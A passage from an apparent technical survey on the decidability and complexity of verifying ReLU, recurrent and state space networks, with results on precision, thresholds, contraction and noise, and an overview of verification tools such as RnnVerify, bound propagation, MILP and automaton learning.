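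A more direct method is to split the problem into cases by which ReLUs are active, meaning that their argument is at least 0. Take the one-unit network from the introduction, h' = ReLU(h/2 + x/2 - 1/4), starting at 0. Let each input be any real number from 0 to 1, and ask whether two inputs can produce a final value of at least 3/8. The unit is active or inactive at each of the two steps, so there are four cases.

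- If the unit is inactive at the second step, the final value is 0. This covers two cases.
- If it is inactive only at the first step, the final value is x₂/2 - 1/4, which is at most 1/4.
- If it is active at both steps, the final value is x₁/4 + x₂/2 - 3/8. This reaches 3/8 only if both inputs are 1.

Once we fix which ReLUs are active, the remaining conditions are linear inequalities, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. A nondeterministic machine can guess which ReLUs are active and then solve the inequalities, so reachability for feed-forward ReLU networks is in NP.

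Sälzer and Lange gave this proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) to repair an earlier one by Guy Katz and colleagues. The earlier proof relied on guessing an input and running the network on it, but did not show that a suitable input with a short description exists. The new proof fills this gap by using the fact that a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution of polynomial size. It also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU nodes is at most a fixed k, since there are then at most 2^k cases to try.

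The problem is also NP-hard. The proof starts from logical formulas made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of truth values satisfies all the clauses. A network can compute a clause with three terms a, b and c as

1 - ReLU(1 - a - b - c),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The inputs are real numbers, so the network must also check that each of them is exactly 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in this step in two earlier proofs. One proof treated every negative number as "false", but -3 and -1 behave differently when the network adds 2 to them. A correct check is to compute |x - 1/2| with two ReLUs and require the result to be 1/2.

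Simple networks are no easier in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (0, one negative and one positive). The result for width 4 showed that narrow layers don't make the problem easier either. Bournez and colleagues prove that, for smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, a version of the problem with a fixed error tolerance is NP-complete at width 6, both for a single pass and for a number of iterations written in unary.

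For recurrent ReLU networks over a finite alphabet, non-emptiness for words of at most T letters is NP-complete if T is written in unary and NEXP-complete if T is written in binary. The same results hold for the iterated networks of width 4, but in recurrent networks the input letters supply the machine's guesses instead of an unknown tape.

No algorithm can compute a large enough T for every ReLU network, so unrolling settles the question only if the application limits the length.

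### Fixed precision

If a network has D hidden units and stores each value in k bits, it has at most 2^(kD) hidden states. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) uses this count to turn a fixed-precision RNN into a finite automaton. The search used for Heaviside networks then works unchanged. It needs about kD bits to store the current state, so non-emptiness is in PSPACE if k is constant or written in unary.

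Very low precision is enough to make the problem PSPACE-complete. The Heaviside network that runs several finite automata at once also works with ReLU units, if we use the rule

h'(q, a) = ReLU(S + x_a - 1),

where S is 1 if the automaton's current state leads to q under the letter a, and 0 otherwise. The output is ReLU(1 - R), where R is the number of automata in a rejecting state. If additions start from the bias and stop at -2 instead of going lower, all the numbers in this network are -2, -1, 0 or 1. Two bits per number are therefore enough.

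For comparison, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that non-emptiness is EXPSPACE-complete for fixed-precision transformers. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. A transformer of size N can count up to about 2^(2^N), so the length of its shortest accepted word can be doubly exponential in N. A fixed-precision RNN must repeat a hidden state after at most 2^(kD) letters, so its shortest accepted word cannot be nearly as long.

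In feed-forward networks, fixed precision can make verification harder. Isac and colleagues point out that verifying a network with rounded numbers is PSPACE-hard if the requirements refer to individual bits, whereas the problem for exact ReLU networks is NP-complete.

A checker for a fixed-precision network also has to reproduce the machine's arithmetic exactly, including the order of additions. The one-unit network from the introduction showed that a property proved for the exact network can fail for the program that runs it, and vice versa.

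### State space models and growing precision

State space models are a modern kind of recurrent network that competes with transformers in language modelling. The hidden state of each layer follows the rule

h(t) = A(x(t)) h(t-1) + B(x(t)),

which has no activation function. A feed-forward network then processes the hidden state and passes the result to the next layer. In time-invariant models, the matrix A is the same at every step. In diagonal models, such as Mamba, A can change with the input, but each hidden unit feeds back only to itself.

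State space models contain ReLUs in the feed-forward networks between their layers, unlike networks whose only activation is the identity. Alsmann and Lange show that this makes non-emptiness undecidable. They reduce from two-counter machines. Each input letter specifies an action and the program state that follows it, so a word describes a possible run, which the model checks with three layers.

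1. The first layer adds up the changes to each counter.
2. The second layer recovers the previous program state and checks that the step follows the program. It also checks that no counter has dropped below 0 and that a counter is 0 whenever the run says so.
3. The third layer counts the errors.

The model accepts if there are no errors and the last state is the halting state.

To recover the previous state, the second layer stores each bit x(t) by the rule h(t) = h(t-1)/4 + x(t). The value h(t) always lies in one of four separate intervals.

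| Previous bit | Current bit | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | from 0 to 1/12 |
| 1 | 0 | from 1/4 to 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | from 1 to 13/12 |
| 1 | 1 | from 5/4 to 4/3 |

As with the base-4 stacks, the gaps let a continuous function read the previous bit. They also leave room for rounding errors, so six bits are enough to store the value.

The counters are the only numbers in this construction that grow. After n letters a counter is at most n, which takes about log n bits, or 30 bits for a billion letters. Non-emptiness therefore remains undecidable if the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. This also holds for ReLU RNNs, because the counters in the networks that simulate programs also grow by at most 1 per letter. Limiting the precision makes non-emptiness decidable only if the limit does not depend on the input length.

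Alsmann and Lange then limit either the length of the input or the number of bits.

| Restriction | Time-invariant models | Diagonal models |
|---|---|---|
| None | undecidable | undecidable |
| Precision logarithmic in the length | undecidable | undecidable |
| Length limit in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length limit in binary | NP-hard, in NEXP | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |
| Constant number of bits | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete from 6 bits |
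| Number of bits in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Number of bits in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

NP-hardness is proved by reduction from the problem of choosing columns of a matrix that add up to a given vector. Each letter stands for a column. The model adds up the columns for the letters it reads, counts how often each letter occurs, and accepts if the sum equals the given vector and no letter occurs twice.

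For PSPACE-hardness, Alsmann and Lange translate formulas of linear temporal logic into diagonal models with one or two layers for each part of the formula. The model reads the word backwards, so that a statement about the future becomes a statement about letters it has already seen. To evaluate "φ until ψ", it updates a value u by the rule

u' = ψ + φ × u,

where φ and ψ are 1 if the formulas hold at the current position and 0 otherwise. If both hold at many positions in a row, u keeps growing and no longer fits into six bits. Multiplying by "φ and not ψ" instead of φ solves this problem, since u then stays at 0 or 1.

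The product φ × u requires a matrix A that depends on the input, so the proof does not apply to time-invariant models. It remains open whether non-emptiness is easier for time-invariant models. A ReLU RNN does not need an input-dependent matrix for this product, because its recurrence can compute the product of two bits as ReLU(φ + u - 1).

### Does finite hardware make undecidability irrelevant?

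Every physical computer has finite memory, so every network that runs on one is a finite automaton. This might suggest that undecidability has no practical consequences.

But the number of states is enormous. The 12-unit network from the PCP reduction has up to 2^768 states in 64-bit arithmetic, or about 10^231. A hidden layer of 1,000 units with 16 bits each has up to 2^16,000 states, which is a 4,817-digit number. Since the problem is PSPACE-complete, we should not expect any method to avoid exponential time in all cases. Likewise, a laptop has finitely many memory states, so an algorithm can in principle decide whether any program on it will halt, but there are too many states to list in practice.

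Non-emptiness is decidable at each fixed precision, but no algorithm can compute, for every ReLU network, a number of bits k at which the rounded network gives the same answer as the exact one. If such an algorithm existed, we could search the k-bit network's finite automaton and so decide non-emptiness for exact networks, which is impossible.

Finally, the network may be only part of a larger system. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, connect a small recurrent controller to an external grid of symbols that grows as needed. At each step, the controller reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves. It can imitate any finite-state controller at finite precision, so the combined system can simulate any Turing machine. A controller with 4,335 parameters learned to simulate Turing machines from 75 recorded runs of five programs, on inputs of at most five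 symbols. It then handled ten tasks, including five with new programs, on inputs of up to 500 symbols, the largest size tested.

It is undecidable whether such a system ever reaches a given state, even though its controller is a finite automaton. An agent that can write and reread files has the same kind of external memory. Its disk is finite, like its hidden state, but much larger, so searching all the possible states is even less feasible.

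### Thresholds that no output approaches

The networks built from PCP have outputs that come arbitrarily close to the threshold. For probabilistic automata, ruling this out is enough to make non-emptiness decidable. Rabin (1963), in *Probabilistic Automata*, calls a threshold isolated if every word's value differs from it by at least some fixed gap δ > 0. Rabin's motivation was practical. We can estimate a word's value by running the automaton on it many times, but we need more runs the closer the value is to the threshold. If the threshold is isolated, the same number of runs is enough for every word.

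Rabin proved that a PFA with an isolated threshold recognises a regular language. Suppose that the words u and v lead to different answers after the same continuation w, so that the automaton accepts uw and rejects vw. The values of uw and vw are then at least 2δ apart. Reading w cannot increase the total difference between two lists of state probabilities, so the lists after u and v also differ by at least 2δ in total. The probabilities in each list add up to 1, so all the lists lie in a bounded region, which has room for only finitely many lists that are this far apart. A finite automaton can therefore keep track of all the differences that matter. For a PFA with n states, one of them accepting, it needs at most

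(1 + 1/δ)^(n-1)

states.

One of Rabin's examples is a two-state automaton that reads the letters 0 and 2. Reading 0 changes the value p to p/3, and reading 2 changes it to p/3 + 2/3. The value is below 1/3 after a 0 and at least 2/3 after a 2, so the threshold 1/2 is isolated with a gap of 1/6, and the automaton accepts the words that end in 2. With other thresholds, it accepts the words that end in at least n 2s. A deterministic automaton needs n + 1 states to accept these words, while Rabin's formula gives a bound of 1 + 3^(n+1). For n = 5, that is 6 states compared with a bound of 730.

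If we know δ, we can decide non-emptiness by testing every word no longer than the bound on the number of states. But no algorithm can determine in general whether a threshold is isolated. *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) credits this result to Bertoni and colleagues, and *Two Undecidability Results in Probabilistic Automata Theory* (Kilian, 1985) also proves it. So we need some other reason to believe there is a gap.

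An isolated threshold does not make non-emptiness decidable for ReLU networks. When a network simulates a program, its halting unit outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the threshold 1/2 is isolated with a gap of 1/2, but non-emptiness is still undecidable. An isolated threshold does not guarantee a regular language either, since the network for MAJORITY, which is not regular, outputs only whole numbers and so also has 1/2 as an isolated threshold.

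Rabin's proof fails for these networks because it uses two properties of probabilities that hidden values may lack. First, probabilities are bounded, but a hidden value used as a counter can grow without limit. Second, reading a letter never increases the distance between two probability distributions, but removing a symbol from a base-4 stack multiplies differences between hidden values by 4.

If a ReLU network has both properties, the same proof works. Suppose that all n hidden values stay between 0 and 1 and that δ is 0.01. We measure the distance between two hidden states by the largest difference in any unit. Suppose also that reading a letter never increases this distance and that the outputs of two states differ by at most their distance. We divide each unit's interval from 0 to 1 into 51 equal parts, which splits the set of hidden states into 51^n cells. Two states in the same cell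 are less than 0.02 apart, so they lead to the same answer after every continuation. The network is therefore equivalent to a finite automaton with at most 51^n states.

### Networks that forget

Contraction is a stronger condition that gives a much better bound. A network is a contraction if there is a number c below 1 such that reading any letter reduces the distance between any two hidden states to at most c times its previous value. After t more letters, the states reached from two different beginnings of a word are at most c^t times as far apart as they were, so the effect of the beginning on the hidden state shrinks exponentially.

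The slope of ReLU is never more than 1, so a ReLU network is a contraction if the absolute values of each hidden unit's weights in W add up to at most c. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so for a sigmoid network the sum can be as large as 4c.

Hammer and Tiňo (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, studied contracting networks with squashing activation functions, such as the sigmoid. The output of a definite memory machine depends only on a fixed number of the most recent inputs. They proved that such a machine can approximate any contracting network to any desired accuracy, on inputs of any length, and that contracting networks can simulate every definite memory machine. Training usually starts with small weights, so networks begin with a bias towards short memory.

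Forgetting alone does not make non-emptiness decidable. In the direct reduction from PCP, each letter shrinks the stored strings by a factor of at least 2, so on the states the network can reach, old letters quickly lose their influence. A few changes turn the whole network into a contraction with c = 1/2. For an instance with five letters, they are as follows.

- Replace each 0 in the codes by 1000 and each 1 by 1111. Every code then has at least four bits, so each unit that stores a string has five recurrent weights of at most 1/16.
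- Let the comparing units compute ReLU((v₁ - v₂)/20) and ReLU((v₂ - v₁)/20), and multiply them by 20 in the output layer. Each has ten recurrent weights of size 1/20.
- Start the unit s at 4 and use the rule s' = ReLU(s/2 - 1). As before, it is 1 after the first letter and 0 from then on.

The network still accepts a word exactly when the PCP instance has the corresponding solution. Non-emptiness is therefore undecidable even for ReLU networks that halve every distance at each step. A definite memory machine can approximate this network's output, but an approximation is not enough to determine whether the output reaches 1/2 or only comes very close.

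Together, forgetting and an isolated threshold are sufficient. Let D be the largest distance between two reachable hidden states, and suppose that the outputs of two states differ by at most L times their distance. Take a word with more than m letters, and compare it with the word that consists of its last m letters only. Before these m letters, the hidden states are at most D apart, so the two final outputs differ by at most

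L × c^m × D.

If the outputs differ by less than 2δ, they cannot lie on opposite sides of the threshold, because each is at least δ away from it. Whether the network accepts a word then depends only on the word's last m letters, so if the network accepts any word, it accepts one with at most m letters.

For c = 1/2, D = 1, L = 1 and δ = 0.01, we need 2^-m to be less than 0.02. This holds for m = 6, since 1/64 is about 0.016. Over a two-letter alphabet there are 2 + 4 + ... + 64 = 126 nonempty words of at most six letters, and testing them decides non-emptiness. This count doesn't depend on the number of hidden units n, whereas the bound of 51^n for networks that merely avoid increasing distances grows exponentially with n.

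We can decide this without knowing the gap. We first compute an upper bound on D from the weights and use it in place of D. Then, for m = 1, 2, 3, ..., we run the network on all words of at most m letters. If the network accepts one of these words, the answer is yes. If all their outputs are below the threshold by more than L × c^m × D, no word of more than m letters can reach the threshold, and the answer is no. This procedure halts on every contracting network unless the outputs get arbitrarily close to the threshold from below without reaching it.

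The one-unit network from the introduction is a contraction with c = 1/2, and its states lie between 0 and 1/2. With a threshold of 0.51, testing the two one-letter words is enough to prove that the network accepts nothing. Their outputs are 0 and 1/4, and the output of a longer word differs from that of its last letter by at most 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so no output exceeds 1/2. With a threshold of exactly 1/2, the same estimate doesn't rule out an output of 1/2, however many words we test, so we need the invariant from the introduction for the proof.

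The procedure also computes the largest output of a contracting network (or the limit that the outputs approach) to any precision. The undecidability result with a wide margin shows that no algorithm can do this for all probabilistic automata, and therefore none can for all ReLU networks. If an engineer can accept an undecided answer when the largest output is within 0.001 of the threshold, a finite computation can check non-emptiness for contracting networks.

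However, contraction excludes many useful networks. To remember whether an alarm has ever sounded, a network must keep two hidden states apart indefinitely. A contraction brings them closer at every step, so it cannot keep a fixed gap between the two outputs.

### Noise

In analog hardware, small random errors disturb every hidden value, which limits how much information a network can store in each value's digits. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen study systems in which a random disturbance moves the hidden state after each step. Such a system recognises a language if, for some fixed ρ > 0, it gives the right answer on every word with probability at least 1/2 + ρ.

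They prove that such a system can recognise only regular languages, however small the noise is. This holds even if the weights are arbitrary real numbers and the system can compute indefinitely after reading its input. The theorem requires that the hidden states are bounded and that the noise has a piecewise continuous probability density. It therefore applies to sigmoid and saturated-linear networks, but to ReLU networks only if their hidden values are bounded.

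The result resembles Rabin's theorem. The margin ρ corresponds to the gap around an isolated threshold, and the probability distribution over hidden states replaces the list of state probabilities. There are infinitely many hidden states, so even in a bounded region, infinitely many distributions could be far apart from one another. The noise prevents this by blurring every distribution, which removes fine detail. The proof gives an explicit bound on the size of the equivalent finite automaton in terms of the number of hidden values, the size of the region and the density of the noise.

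An earlier paper by Mike Casey had claimed this result for networks with bounded noise and perfectly reliable answers. Maass and Orponen found that its proof relied on the false statement that a closed and bounded set can contain only finitely many disjoint sets with nonempty interior. In fact, infinitely many disjoint intervals fit between 0 and 1, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. Maass and Orponen's own proof does not need this statement.

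The languages a noisy network can recognise depend on the kind of noise. If the noise moves each hidden value by at most a fixed amount, some network can recognise any given regular language over two letters with perfect reliability, provided that amount is small enough for that language. The network can store bits as the sigmoid unit did, so small errors shrink at every step.

Gaussian noise has no such limit, so every step carries a small chance of a large error. Maass and Sontag show that a network with this kind of noise cannot even recognise the words that begin with 0. The first letter's effect on the probabilities of the hidden states shrinks as the word gets longer, so for long words the network can no longer give the right answer with a fixed margin.

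Rabin had found a similar effect in PFAs whose transition probabilities are all positive. For example, if every transition probability in a two-state automaton is at least 0.1, each letter reduces the difference between two probability distributions over the states to at most 0.8 times its previous value. The automaton is therefore a contraction, and if its threshold is isolated, whether it accepts a word depends only on a fixed number of the most recent letters. Rabin also proved that small changes in the probabilities do not change which words such an automaton accepts.

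## What verification tools do instead

Ideally, a verification tool for ReLU networks would always halt, always answer yes or no, cover inputs of every length, and never be wrong about the exact network. By Theorem 2, every tool must fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Unrolling the network | unbounded length |
| Searching for an invariant | a definite answer, since the result may be "unknown" |
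| Propagating bounds | a definite answer, and usually unbounded length |
| Learning a finite automaton | termination, and certainty when it finds no error |
| Sampling hidden states | certainty |

Unrolling is exact, but the unrolled network grows with the length of the input, so the method soon becomes too slow. The other methods are designed to avoid this growth.

### Searching for an invariant

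The introduction used an invariant to prove that a one-unit network accepts nothing. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Yuval Jacoby, Clark Barrett and Guy Katz automated the search for such proofs. Their tool, RnnVerify, looks only for invariants in which the bounds on each hidden value grow in proportion to the number of steps.

One example is a network with a single hidden unit h that starts at 0 and follows the rule h' = ReLU(h + x). Every input x lies between -3 and 3, and the question is whether h can reach 16 within five steps. The proposed invariant is that h is at most 3(t - 1) before step t. The proof shows that this bound holds at the start, that each step preserves it, and that it keeps h at or below 15 through five steps.

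1. Before step 1, h is 0, and so is the bound.
2. If h is at most 3(t - 1) before step t, then it is at most 3(t - 1) + 3 = 3t afterwards, which is the bound for the next step.
3. Before step 5, h is at most 12, so it is at most 15 afterwards and never reaches 16.

The second and third parts involve a single application of the layer, with h and t as additional inputs, so a tool for feed-forward networks can check them. The size of the network it checks does not depend on the number of steps.

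RnnVerify finds the factor 3 by binary search. It increases the factor if the second part fails, because the bound is too tight, and decreases it if only the third part fails, because the bound is too loose. When a layer has several units, their bounds depend on one another, so the tool computes all the factors together by mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a method for solving systems of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

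The search can fail even if the network meets the requirement, so a failed search doesn't settle whether the network is safe. In the one-unit network from the introduction, h' = ReLU(h/2 + x/2 - 1/4), h never reaches 1/2. If the first input is 1, h goes from 0 to 1/4, so the factor must be at least 1/4. Even with a factor of 1/4, the invariant allows h to be 1/2 before step 3, and another input of 1 would then keep it at 1/2. The third part of the proof therefore fails, although h is at most 3/8 before step 3. The constant bound "h is below 1/2" would prove the requirement for words of every length, but it does not have the form the search requires.

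Jacoby, Barrett and Katz tested RnnVerify on six ReLU networks that identify a speaker from a voice sample. Each had about 220 neurons, including one or two recurrent layers of two to eight units. The tool had to prove that changing every input value by at most 0.01 could not move the second-ranked speaker ahead of the first after a fixed number of steps, from 2 to 20. It succeeded in 1,919 of 2,850 cases (67%), with a median time of 5.39 seconds, and left the rest undecided. The queries did not cover the other 18 speakers, so a proof does not rule out one of them overtaking the first.

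RnnVerify's results depended strongly on the number of recurrent units. It proved every case for the two networks with two units in each recurrent layer. For the network with eight units in one layer, it proved all 25 cases at two steps, but only 2 of 25 from four steps onwards. On a smaller network, it answered a query covering 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

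### Propagating bounds

Instead of guessing bounds and then checking them, a tool can calculate them one step at a time. Interval bound propagation keeps a lower and an upper bound for each unit and computes new bounds from the old ones. This is fast, but it ignores relationships between units. Hosseini and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1:

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ - x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

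z' = ReLU(z + y₁ - y₂)

Since y₁ is never larger than y₂, z stays at 0 if it starts there. But y₁ can be as large as 1 and y₂ as small as 0, so the upper bound for z increases by 1 at every step.

More precise tools preserve some of these relationships by bounding each unit with linear formulas in the inputs. They lose precision when the argument of a ReLU can be positive or negative. For example, if the argument x is between -1 and 1, a tool may replace ReLU(x) with the range from x/2 to (x + 1)/2. At x = 0, this range is 0 to 1/2, although the true value is 0. In a recurrent network, the error feeds into the next step and can accumulate.

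Verification tools can split the problem into two cases, according to whether a ReLU is active, because the ReLU is linear in each case. Every split can double the number of cases, so the tool has to choose carefully which ReLUs to split. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, estimate how much each unit at each time step affects the output and select the most influential ones. They split the earliest of these first, so that the splits also tighten the bounds for later steps.

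The experiments used networks with 16 to 128 hidden units, images cut into 8 to 32 steps, and pen strokes of 30 to 45 steps. Each test increased the permitted disturbance until linear bounds alone no longer gave a proof, then applied splitting. With 64 ReLU units, splitting gave a proof for 32 of 50 images at 8 steps, but only 12 of 50 at 32 steps. For strokes of 45 steps, it succeeded in 3 of 50 cases. The remaining cases are undecided, as they are when an invariant fails.

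Splitting also improves the bounds for sigmoid and tanh, even though it doesn't make either function linear. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) calculates good splitting points for such functions in advance and stores them in a table. This method is part of α,β-CROWN, the general-purpose verifier that won the international neural network verification competitions in 2023 and 2024.

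### Bounds for every length

If the bounds level off, they give an invariant that holds for inputs of every length. Suppose a unit starts at 0 and follows the rule h' = h/2 + u, where u lies between 0 and 1. Its upper bounds are 1, 3/2, 7/4 and so on, approaching 2. If h is between 0 and 2, then h/2 + u is too, so h never leaves this interval.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, derive formulas for such limits in multilayer diagonal models, such as Mamba, whose feedback factors are at least 0 and below 1. Their certificates cover a document preceded by any number of copies of a passage, with different small changes in each copy. The calculation time does not depend on the number of copies. Another version covers every preceding text over a chosen set of tokens, but in the tests it was informative mainly for a single repeated token.

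In other networks, interval bounds can grow forever even though the network is a contraction. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, each step rotates a pair of hidden values by 45 degrees, scales it by about 0.85, and adds an input of size at most ε. The pair never gets further than 4.7ε from the origin. But intervals for the two values form an upright square, and a square rotated by 45 degrees only fits into an upright square that is √2 times as wide. The bounds therefore grow by a factor of about 0.85 × √2 ≈ 1.2 at each step, and after 50 steps they exceed 22,000ε. Using discs instead of squares prevents this growth, because a rotated disc is still a disc of the same size.

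Discs do not help with networks whose gates read the hidden state, such as LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler gated design). In Xie and Alanwar's trained models of this kind, the intervals became too wide to be useful after a few dozen tokens.

Networks can also be trained to be easier to verify. When Xie and Alanwar included the certificate for repeated passages in the training objective, small networks based on minGRU, a simplified GRU, kept almost as many certificates with the added text as without it. Their accuracy always stayed above 80%, whereas Mamba's fell below 78% in two of three runs. The certificates apply to exact arithmetic, not to the 32-bit arithmetic of a deployed model.

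### Agents with memory

A controller's actions affect its next observations, so a tool has to track both the network and its environment. The counter networks imply that verifying the two together is undecidable, even if the environment only returns each output as the next input. Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that a feed-forward ReLU controller with three inputs and three outputs is enough for undecidability.

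For requirements about a fixed number of steps, Hosseini and colleagues first try bound propagation. If that fails, they use MILP to solve the exact system of inequalities and yes-or-no variables for all the steps. The bounds settle some of these variables beforehand. In the example above, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the ReLU that computes y₂ is always active.

Requirements without a time limit need other methods, and the result may be "unknown".

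- To prove that something always holds, the tool can collect the reachable states until another step adds no new ones. It can also start with all conceivable states and apply the update until every remaining state meets the requirement.
- To prove that something eventually happens, it can show that it happens within a fixed number of steps in every run.
- To disprove that something eventually happens, it can look for a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal, since such a run can repeat forever.

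The published pseudocode for the last method contains an error. It reports a loop whenever the same state is reachable at two different times, even if no single run visits it twice. Suppose x starts at 0 or 1 and increases by 1 at every step until it reaches 10. The value 1 is reachable both at the start and after one step, so the pseudocode would wrongly report that x might never reach 10. A correct search must check that both visits occur in the same run.

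Hosseini and colleagues timed their exact method on a simulated lunar lander whose controller had two recurrent layers of 32 units. The requirement was that the lander's tilt stay below a given limit after a fixed number of steps. The table shows the range of times, in seconds, for three limits.

| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Direct MILP (2023) | MILP with bounds (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | at most 0.1 |
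| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

On ten-step runs, the newest method is about four times as fast as its 2023 predecessor. The "order of magnitude" improvement in the paper's abstract applies only to the shortest runs, where bound propagation alone is often enough.

In another test, the controller had to keep a pole balanced on a cart forever. The tool proved this for a controller with two layers of 16 units in 5 to 12 seconds, depending on the permitted angle. It found a violation for a single layer of 16 units in under 3 seconds. For a single layer of 32 units, it took 41 seconds to find an invariant for the strictest limit on the angle. That invariant also proves that the controller meets the looser limits, but the tool checked each limit separately and ran out of time on two of them.

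These environments involve sines and cosines, which the tool replaces by piecewise linear approximations. Its results therefore apply to the approximate environment.

### Learning an automaton

Another approach uses only the network's answers, not its weights. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) combines this approach with the automaton search that decides questions about Heaviside networks. Each requirement is a regular language that contains every word the network is allowed to accept. The method repeats the following steps.

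1. Run the network on selected words and build a small finite automaton that gives the same answers. Dana Angluin's learning algorithm L*, published in 1987, chooses the words.
2. Check whether this automaton accepts a forbidden word. If it does, run the network on that word. If the network accepts it too, report an error and stop. Otherwise, use the word to correct the automaton.
3. If the automaton accepts no forbidden word, test random words to see whether the network accepts any that the automaton rejects. If so, use such a word to correct the automaton. If not, report that the network meets the requirement.

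A reported error is always real, because the network itself has accepted the forbidden word. A positive result is only statistical. With the settings used in the experiments, it gives at least 99.95% confidence that a random word has a less than 0.05% chance of being wrongly accepted. The first random test needs about 16,600 words for this. If the chance of wrong acceptance were 0.05% or more, the probability of finding no wrongly accepted word among them would be at most 0.025%. Each later test adds enough words to halve this limit, so the total risk stays below 0.05%.

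The guarantee depends on how the tool draws its random words. If a word has a 0.1 probability of ending after each letter, only about 0.003% of words have 100 letters or more. A network that accepts exactly these words is more likely than not to pass the first random test of whether it accepts no words. The ReLU networks that simulate programs behave this way when the program runs for a long time before halting.

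The method may also run forever, since L* is only guaranteed to finish if the network's language is regular.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained LSTM networks on 30 random automata with up to 30 states and checked the networks against 138 requirements. They compared their method with random testing alone and with learning a complete automaton before checking it.

| Method | Requirements with an error found | Average time | Average length of the forbidden word |
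|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 |
| Learning first, then checking | 30 | 444 s | 7 |
| Learning and checking together | 109 | 21 s | 11 |

The combined method therefore missed at least 13 errors that random testing found, but it was faster, and the words it found were shorter and easier to interpret. Loops in the learned automaton can also point to families of errors. One network wrongly accepted abcee, and the automaton had a loop for abce. Repeating abce up to 100 times always gave another wrongly accepted word. The researchers found such families for 81 of the 109 errors.

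### Estimating how often a network fails

Sometimes it is enough to know how often an agent would choose a bad action. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) estimate the proportion of an agent's possible hidden states that lead to a bad action in a given situation. They prove that calculating this proportion exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

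The tool draws random hidden states and keeps those that a classifier labels as reachable in that situation. The classifier learns from hidden states recorded while the agent was training. The following results are for agents that have GRU layers of 4 to 12 units and must avoid obstacles on a grid.

| Grid | Units | Baseline with linear bounds | Sampling | Stated margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
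| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.44% in 223 s | 1.42% in 0.03 s | 1.0 points |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% in 0.02 s | 1.05 points |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | no result after 45 minutes | 0.79% in 0.02 s | 2.61 points |

The classifier is essential because most random hidden states can never occur. Without it, the estimate for the smallest grid is 24%. For the largest grid, the margin of error is bigger than the estimate, so the true proportion could be close to 0 or above 3%.

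The margins of error are also valid only if the classifier is as accurate on random hidden states as on the recorded ones used to test it. The classifier may reject states that the agent can reach but that never occurred in training, and the estimate then leaves out any bad actions those states cause.
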